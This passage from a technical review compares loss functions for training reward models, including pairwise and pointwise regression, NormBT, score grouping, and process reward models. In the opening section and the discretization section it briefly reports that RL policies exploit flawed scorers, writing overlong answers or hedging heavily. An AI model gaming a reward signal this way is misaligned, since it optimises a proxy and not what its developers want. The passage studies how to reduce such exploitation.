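| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
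| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The scorer gained on hard pairs and lost on easy ones, as would be expected if it had stopped rewarding elaborate style. It didn't get better overall at telling answers apart. Still, the change is useful in reinforcement learning, where a policy can exploit a scorer that gives long answers higher scores. With $\lambda = 0.001$, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with the changed scorer wrote answers 39% shorter than one trained with the ordinary scorer. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the other policy.

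### Distant pairs get larger updates

The uneven distances between features also affect how much the scorer learns from each pair. For the last layer's weights, the Bradley–Terry gradient has length

$$\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\|h_w-h_l\|,$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the two answers' features. Xie and colleagues object to the distance factor, which reflects only how different the answers look to the network, not how wrong the prediction is.

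Suppose a correct program and a program with one wrong variable have features at a distance of 1, and the scorer gives them equal scores. The contrastive loss's gradient for this pair has length 0.5. A refusal and a harmful answer have features at a distance of 10, and the scorer already rates the refusal 2 points higher. The gradient for this pair has length 1.19, more than twice as large, although the scorer needs to learn more about the first pair. A scorer can therefore keep spreading obvious pairs apart while its scores for subtle pairs stay compressed.

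Xie and colleagues confirmed on RewardBench that, among pairs with nearly equal score gaps, gradients grew with the distance between the two responses' features. Pairs from reasoning tasks, many of which contrast correct code with slightly broken code, had the closest features and the smallest gradients.

Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

$$\frac{\mu}{\|h_w-h_l\|},$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of the distances. If the average is 5, the weight is 5 for the two programs and 0.5 for the refusal pair. Their gradients become 2.5 and 0.60, so the tied pair now counts for more. The correction doesn't equalise the score gaps themselves, because a given change in the weights still moves the scores of distant answers further apart.

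In tests with two small language models, each trained on two datasets, NormBT raised the RewardBench average by 1.2 to 1.7 points and reasoning accuracy by 3.3 to 7.6 points. In a repeat with five random seeds, the average rose by 1.5 points and reasoning accuracy by 5.2, with reported uncertainties of 0.6 and 2.1. These results are more convincing than most comparisons of losses on RewardBench because the gain appears where the theory predicts it and holds across seeds.

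Losses that use the rated gaps helped less. On one dataset, the Margin loss from Llama 2 lowered the average score for both models, while the Scaled loss from HelpSteer2-Preference raised it by 0.3 points for one model and lowered it by 0.4 for the other. Both losses change the weight on a pair's prediction error but don't change the distance factor. Score-gap regression has the same factor, so adding it to a contrastive term wouldn't remove the bias either.

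NormBT gives the largest weights to pairs of answers with nearly identical features. The answers in such a pair may be equally good, in which case the preference label may be close to random. Xie and colleagues reduced this problem by using curated data and removing pairs with equal ratings, but noisier data might need a limit on the weights.

### Different scores for equally good answers

Separating subtle pairs helps only if one answer is really better. Paraphrases of an answer should get similar scores, and *reWordBench* (2025) trains reward models to score them that way. This roughly halved the accuracy lost on RewardBench's hard chat tasks when the inputs were altered. Policies trained with the more robust scorers won up to 59% of comparisons against policies trained with a standard scorer.

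Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, generalise the idea to any answers of equal quality. They replace accuracy with two measures that treat score gaps below a tolerance $\epsilon$ as ties. Discriminative ability is the chance that a better answer scores higher than a worse one by more than $\epsilon$. Specificity is the chance that two equally good answers score within $\epsilon$ of each other, so a scorer with low specificity is oversensitive.

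One example is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers. A Skywork reward model scored Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, scored −18.8. With a tolerance of 3, the model's discriminative ability on this prompt was 83% and its specificity was 25%.

A scorer can be oversensitive even if it never misorders a pair. Suppose good answers have a true value of 1 and bad ones 0, and the scorer adds an error of up to half a point either way. Every good answer still scores higher than every bad one, but two good answers can differ by almost a full point. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that, if all errors in that range are equally likely, the average of the two measures can't exceed 83% at any tolerance. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 raises both measures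 to 100%.

Real reward models have no known threshold, so Viswanathan and colleagues group the answers to each prompt by their scores:

1. The program scores each answer four times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units, and uses the variation to estimate the uncertainty of the score.
2. For each pair of answers, it calculates the probability that their scores differ by less than a chosen amount, such as 10 points for the Skywork models.
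3. It merges answers into groups in which every pair has a high enough probability of being that close.
4. It replaces the scores with whole numbers, giving each group its rank.

This deliberately creates the clustering that Lian and colleagues tried to avoid. It is useful when the groups match real differences in quality, but it can't correct a wrong ranking. In the Wimbledon example, if the estimated uncertainty is small, a 10-point limit would put Farah in the same group as Sock.

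The table shows the effect on four public reward models, using RewardBench 2 prompts that have several correct answers. The last column is the share of prompts where every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability: original → grouped | Specificity: original → grouped | All correct answers ahead: original → grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 99.0 → 74.5 |
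| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 88.2 → 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 83.3 → 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 68.6 → 36.3 |

Grouping raised the average of the two new measures for every model, but the results in the last column were much worse, because one wrong answer in the top group is enough to fail a prompt. Specificity also treats all wrong answers as equally bad, an assumption Lian and colleagues reject for failing videos.

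Viswanathan and colleagues tested this more directly with reinforcement learning. They trained a reward model on a mixture in which 80% of pairs rewarded following instructions and 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the original scores learned to hedge heavily and followed instructions less well. A policy trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept its accuracy. Grouping also stops GRPO from magnifying meaningless differences, because answers that all fall in one group produce no update.

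They ran 24 comparisons with the four public reward models on mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks, and count ten clear gains and no clear losses. The largest gains came where training on the original scores had broken down. With ArmoRM and the stronger KL penalty, the score on the MATH benchmark rose from 20.8 to 45.1, still below the untrained policy's 47.2. With Skywork V2, the score fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one of three runs failed. This drop would count as a clear loss if the failed run hadn't made the results so variable. Grouping seems to make some failures less likely, but it doesn't prevent them all.

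Razin and colleagues showed that a policy learns slowly when its rewards have low variance. Viswanathan and colleagues reply that score differences between good and bad answers help the policy, while differences among equally good answers mislead it. A wide spread therefore doesn't prove that a model can tell good answers from bad ones. In the Wimbledon example, the Skywork model's scores for five correct names and two wrong ones span more than 20 points, but about 60% of their variance comes from differences between names that should score the same.

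## Pointwise and pairwise losses compared on the same data

Lee and colleagues compare pointwise and score-gap regression on the same ratings, so neither loss benefits from better labels. They ask when fitting the rating gaps between answers to the same prompt leads to better answer choices than fitting each rating separately.

In their model, the true reward for answer $a$ to prompt $x$ has two parts:

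$$r(x,a) = f(x,a) + b(x).$$

The scorer can learn $f$ but may be unable to represent the offset $b$, which depends only on the prompt. Real ratings could easily contain such offsets. An easy question may get high ratings whatever the answer, and a lenient annotator may raise the ratings of every answer to a prompt. The offset doesn't affect which answer is best or which policy maximises reward under a KL penalty.

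### How an offset can reverse the order

Lee and colleagues use an example with two prompts and two kinds of answer, detailed and brief, to prove that pointwise regression can fail. For each prompt, the table gives each answer's reward and its share of that prompt's training data.

| | Detailed | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 7 (25%) | 6 (75%) |
| Prompt 2 | 1 (75%) | 0 (25%) |

The detailed answer's reward is one point higher than the brief answer's at both prompts, and prompt 1 adds 6 to both rewards. Suppose the scorer's only input is whether an answer is detailed or brief. Pointwise regression gives each kind its average reward, which is $0.25 \times 7 + 0.75 \times 1 = 2.5$ for detailed answers and $0.75 \times 6 + 0.25 \times 0 = 4.5$ for brief ones. The scorer therefore always picks the brief answer and loses one point at each prompt.

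More data doesn't help. When the choice is between these scores and a correct pair, the chance that training on 100 prompts selects the correct pair is below 1 in 5,000.

Score-gap regression uses the differences $7-6=1$ at the first prompt and $1-0=1$ at the second, so the offset cancels. The method needs only one prompt for which the data include both kinds of answer. With two answers to each of 20 prompts, the chance that no prompt has both kinds is below 1 in 10,000.

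The failure depends on uneven sampling. If both kinds were equally common at each prompt, pointwise regression would score them 4 and 3, the correct gap. But a 60 to 40 split is enough to reverse the order.

It also depends on the scorer not recognising the prompt. A language model does read the prompt, so it can learn at least part of the offset, but it may learn only the prompts' average rewards. Such a scorer would give the four answers 6.5, 6.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Counting the answers equally, its mean squared error is 0.25, compared with 9.25 for a scorer that gives them all the same score. Its separation ratio is 0.99, yet it can't rank the two answers to either prompt. Separating them would reduce the pointwise regression loss only slightly, while the score-gap loss is still no lower than for the scorer that gives every answer the same score.

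### Centring within each prompt

The shortcut of Zhu and colleagues, which computes the score-gap loss without forming the pairs, also works within each prompt. Let $e_j$ be the score minus the rating for answer $j$, and $\bar e$ the average of these errors over the $n$ answers to one prompt. Then

$$\sum_{j<k}(e_j-e_k)^2 = n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(e_j-\bar e)^2.$$

A prompt with 512 answers has 130,816 pairs, but computing the right-hand side takes only two passes over the answers, one to find the average and one to add up the squares. In the example, each prompt has one detailed and one brief answer. Subtracting the prompt's average reward turns rewards of 7 and 6 into 0.5 and −0.5, and turns 1 and 0 into the same two values.

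Developers have to centre the scores as well as the ratings. If they centre only the ratings, pointwise regression gives a gap of 0.75 instead of 1 in the example. Prompt 1 has mostly brief answers and prompt 2 mostly detailed ones, so the average correct score also differs between prompts.

### What the guarantees cover

The first main result concerns a finite set $\mathcal F$ of possible scorers. There are $N_x$ prompts with $N_a$ answers each, or $N = N_xN_a$ ratings in total. Let $E$ be the mean squared error after centring within prompts, which measures errors in the gaps and ignores errors in the level. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

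$$E_{\mathrm{point}} \le 2\varepsilon + \left(\frac{22F^2+4FR}{N_x}+\frac{18\sigma^2}{N}\right)\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta},$$

$$E_{\mathrm{gap}} \le \frac83\left(\frac{7F^2}{N_x}+\frac{12\sigma^2+8FR}{N}\right)\log\frac{2|\mathcal F|}{\delta}.$$

Here $F$ is the largest score that any scorer in the set can give, $R$ is the largest possible rating, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the ratings. The misspecification error $\varepsilon$ is the lowest mean squared error that any scorer in the set achieves on the true rewards. It is 6.75 in the example, and more data does not reduce it. The bound for score-gap regression does not contain this term.

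The $FR$ term also differs between the two bounds. More prompts shrink it in both, but more answers per prompt shrink it only under score-gap regression. With the constants above, this term is smaller for score-gap regression only if each prompt has at least six answers. Both bounds keep a term in $F^2/N_x$, because more answers to old prompts provide little information about new prompts.

These are upper bounds, so a larger bound for pointwise regression doesn't prove that it does worse. With even sampling in the example, $\varepsilon$ rises to 9, but pointwise regression still gets the gap exactly right. The example with uneven sampling is stronger evidence for differencing than the comparison of bounds.

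Differencing removes only errors that are the same for every answer to a prompt. Other errors remain if no available scorer can represent the differences between answers. Lee and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no learning method can avoid a loss that grows with the square root of $\varepsilon$.

### Why differencing can add variance

For linear scorers, which multiply $d$ features by learned weights, neither loss always wins. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error limits are

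$$E_{\mathrm{point}}:\ \text{terms due to } \varepsilon + \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_0^2 d}{N^2}, \qquad E_{\mathrm{gap}}:\ \frac{\sigma^2 d_C}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_C^2 d_C}{N^2}.$$

$d_C$ is the number of feature directions that vary between answers to the same prompt, so it is at most $d$. The constant $\alpha_0$ measures how extreme the most unusual raw features are compared with typical ones, and $\alpha_C$ measures the same for the differences in features between answers.

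One of Lee and colleagues' examples shows how $\alpha_C$ can become large. Every answer has a single feature, equal to 1 for 99% of answers and 2 for the rest, and the reward is an unknown weight times that feature. Pointwise regression can estimate the weight from any answer. Score-gap regression cannot estimate it from two answers with the same feature value, because their ratings differ only by noise, and 98% of pairs have matching values. In this example, $\alpha_0$ is about 2 and $\alpha_C$ is about 7.

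This example assumes that a feature of zero means a reward of zero. If the scorer also had to learn a constant, pointwise regression would lose its advantage, because with only one prompt it would also have to learn the weight from differences between answers. With many prompts, pointwise regression can still use differences between answers to different prompts, which score-gap regression never uses.

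Differencing also removes one observation per prompt, since $n$ ratings contain only $n-1$ independent differences. This removes half the data when each prompt has two answers, an eighth when it has eight, and almost none when it has 512.

### A toy problem with adjustable offsets

Lee and colleagues tested this trade-off on an artificial problem with 15 features, 200 training prompts and eight sampled answers per prompt. The possible answers are the corners of a cube, and the reward depends on the prompt and on which of two opposite faces the answer is on. For each prompt, most of the sampled answers come from one face.

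The table shows how much more reward per prompt the pointwise scorer lost than the score-gap scorer when each picked the answer it scored highest. Positive numbers mean score-gap regression did better. Offset size is measured relative to the learnable part of the reward.

| Answers from the rarer face | No offset | Offset 0.25 | Offset 0.5 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.747 | −0.569 |
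| 2% | −0.004 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.081 | 0.249 |
| 10% | −0.001 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.059 | 0.198 |
| 50% | −0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Without an offset, pointwise regression did better in all eight versions of the problem whenever both faces appeared in the data, but by at most 0.004, whereas picking answers at random would lose about 0.84 per prompt. Score-gap regression did nearly as well even at a 2% share, where only about 30 of the 200 prompts had answers from both faces. With large offsets, score-gap regression did much better than pointwise regression.

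The first row is the exception. If the data never include both faces at the same prompt, score-gap regression can't learn which face is better, so it does no better than chance.

The experiment probably exaggerates the harm from offsets, because the pointwise scorer could not represent them and lacked even a single constant term shared by all prompts. A scorer built on a language model would absorb some of the offset.

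### Language model answers

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 real prompts, each with 1,000 answers written by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and rated by three public reward models. They trained linear scorers on the Llama model's internal states, using 800 of the prompts and between 2 and 512 rated answers per prompt. For each of the other 200 prompts, they used the scorer to pick one of the 1,000 answers and measured how far that answer's reward fell below the highest.

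Score-gap regression lost less reward than pointwise regression under all three reward models when each prompt had at least 64 rated answers. With 512 answers per prompt, it reduced the lost reward by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% under the three models. It had no consistent advantage with fewer than 64 answers.

Human datasets usually have far fewer responses per prompt than this (HelpSteer2, for example, has two), so the result is more relevant to developers who sample many answers and rate them automatically. It also doesn't show that offsets were the cause, because Lee and colleagues didn't measure how much the ratings varied between prompts.

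With 64 or more answers, training used only a sample of the pairs to save computation. This could only have put score-gap regression at a disadvantage, and the centring identity would have made the sampling unnecessary.

### Scorers for reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Offsets between problems should be large here, because almost any sensible step leads to a correct answer on an easy problem and few do on a hard one.

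Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025) found the largest gains for a pairwise loss. In *MASPRM*, they trained scorers to guide teams of language models that solve problems by passing messages. They ran 40 simulations per training problem, scored each final answer 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong, and labeled each step with the average score of the simulations that passed through it. One scorer learned to predict these averages with a squared-error loss. Another used the Bradley–Terry loss to learn which of two possible next steps had the higher average. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when each scorer guided the search.

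| Benchmark | 1.5B scorer: squared error | 1.5B scorer: Bradley–Terry | 7B scorer: squared error | 7B scorer: Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.5 | 69.8 | 73.3 | 82.9 |
| MATH | 44.1 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.8 |
| MMLU | 67.6 | 68.8 | 74.9 | 75.2 |
| LogiQA | 41.9 | 42.2 | 44.4 | 45.5 |

Bradley–Terry did better in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 9.6 points. The benchmarks have 651 to 2,000 test problems, so the five gains of 1.2 points or less could each be noise, but the other three are less likely to be.

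The two losses used the same simulations but different training examples. For Bradley–Terry, Yazdani and colleagues removed duplicate steps and kept at most eight pairs per problem, matching the highest-valued next steps with the lowest-valued ones. The regression scorer trained on every step of the complete transcripts. Part of the gain may therefore come from choosing clearer examples. The team didn't test score-gap regression on the same pairs, which would have shown how much of the gain came from comparing steps within a problem and how much from the Bradley–Terry formula.

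One paper argues that a ranking loss suits search because search ranks candidate steps. That is only partly true of its method, which also averages scores from different branches of the search. The training pairs never compare steps from different branches, so nothing in the loss makes those scores comparable.

Agrawal and colleagues want to keep process reward models from accepting wrong steps. In PRM800K, a widely used training set, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. They argue that training on each label separately with cross-entropy makes models score steps too highly. Their method, PRISM, applies the Bradley–Terry loss to pairs of next steps, one correct and one incorrect, that follow the same partial solution.

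PRISM also creates more pairs by taking a later step from the same solution and labeling it wrong as the next step. For example, the final answer to an equation is wrong as a second step even if it is true. Training starts with easy pairs and moves on to harder ones. The table gives error rates on the PRMBench benchmark.

| Training | Wrong steps passed | Correct steps rejected | Average of the two |
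|---|---|---|---|
| Existing scorer | 69.3% | 4.3% | 36.8% |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 examples | 61.1% | 7.1% | 34.1% |
| Pointwise loss, 132,000 examples with later steps | 67.0% | 6.0% | 36.5% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% | 29.9% |

The pairwise loss did better than the pointwise loss with less than a tenth as many examples, but the examples were different, so these two rows don't isolate the effect of the loss. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, since Agrawal and colleagues describe the pointwise baseline as trained on the same dataset, but PRISM also ordered its pairs by difficulty and discarded the hardest. Ordering made little difference in a smaller test, where it cut the share of wrong steps passed from 61.1% to 60.6%.

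Error rates also depend on the threshold a step's score must exceed to pass. A pairwise loss doesn't fix the level of the scores, so it could lower all of them and reduce false positives without separating good steps from bad ones any better. This doesn't fully explain PRISM's results, because PRISM had a better trade-off between false positives and false negatives across a range of thresholds. Agrawal and colleagues don't report the same check for the pairwise loss alone. Their simulation on matched pairs, in which the Bradley–Terry network was better at near-ties, is still the cleaner comparison of the losses.

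Agrawal and colleagues concentrate on false positives because these limit the accuracy of best-of-N sampling. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and a scorer passes all of the correct ones and 69.3% of the wrong ones. A random choice among the answers that pass is correct 59% of the time, however many answers the policy writes. A second scorer that passes all of the correct answers and only 47.1% of the wrong ones raises this limit to 68%. Agrawal and colleagues' claim that false negatives merely slow the search holds only when there are no false positives. If the second scorer also rejected 12.7% of the correct answers, its limit would fall to 65%.

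Lee and colleagues tried a pairwise loss on reasoning steps too, with 1,000 competition problems and a frozen 7-billion-parameter model. On 100 test problems, search with a linear scorer solved 16 after Bradley–Terry training and 15 after regression. With a small neural network as the scorer, it solved 13 after Bradley–Terry training and 10 after regression. These differences are too small to favour either loss.

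### Earlier results

Fitting the gaps between ratings is much older than reward models for language. In 2007, Cortes, Mohri and Rastogi used squared error on label differences and called the method magnitude-preserving ranking, because it is meant to preserve the sizes of the differences as well as the order.

Lee and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether pairing helps. On Atari games, Christiano and colleagues (2017) found that neither learning from preferences nor regression on game scores consistently led to better play. In ranking experiments by Pahikkala and colleagues (2013), which kind of loss did better depended on the function used to measure the similarity between two items. More recent work on mathematical reasoning and speech quality favours pairwise training. The theory would lead us to expect these mixed results, since the better loss depends on the offsets, the features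 and the sampling of answers.

### What this means for a combined loss

Neither MASPRM nor PRISM tested a combined loss. Lee and colleagues did, in the toy problem, using

$$(1-\alpha)L_{\mathrm{point}}+\alpha L_{\mathrm{gap}},$$

where they halve the score-gap loss to put it on the same scale as the pointwise one. They chose $\alpha$ by testing which value gave the lowest score-gap loss on held-out prompts. The combined loss came close to the better of the two single losses whenever both faces appeared in the data. When one face was missing, it fell behind pointwise regression, because the held-out gaps couldn't reveal the problem.

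Pointwise squared error already contains a gap term, so raising $\alpha$ only reduces the weight on errors in a prompt's average level. A moderate weight may not be enough. In the example with detailed and brief answers, the combined loss is lowest when the detailed answer's score exceeds the brief one's by

$$\frac{11\alpha-8}{4-\alpha}.$$

With equal weights the gap is −0.71, so the model still scores the wrong answer higher. The order becomes correct only when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.73, and the gap reaches its true size of 1 only when the pointwise term is removed. A Bradley–Terry term would need more than twice the weight of the pointwise term to correct the order.

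The outlook is better if the offsets are unrelated to which answers the data contain. Suppose each prompt has two answers, the offsets have variance $\tau^2$ and the rating noise has variance $\sigma^2$. If both are normally distributed and the scorer can't represent the offsets, the maximum-likelihood loss is

$$e_1^2+e_2^2+\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}(e_1-e_2)^2.$$

This is pointwise regression plus a score-gap term whose weight depends on the data. The term disappears when there are no offsets and has weight 1 when the offsets vary as much as the noise. With $n$ answers per prompt, errors in the score gaps should count $1+n\tau^2/\sigma^2$ times as much as errors in a prompt's average score. The loss should therefore be closer to pure score-gap regression when there are more answers per prompt, which fits the trend in the language model experiment.

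Developers who also need meaningful score levels can keep a very small pointwise term. A weight of 0.01 was enough in the speech experiments of Yadav and colleagues. MASPRM and PRISM instead prevent unlimited spread by restricting scores to between −1 and 1 and between 0 and 1, respectively. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this limits the better step's chance of winning to 88% in MASPRM, where the largest possible gap is 2, and 73% in PRISM, where it is 1. The loss therefore keeps pushing the scores of clear pairs towards the two ends of the range, where they could cluster. Neither paper reports its score distribution.
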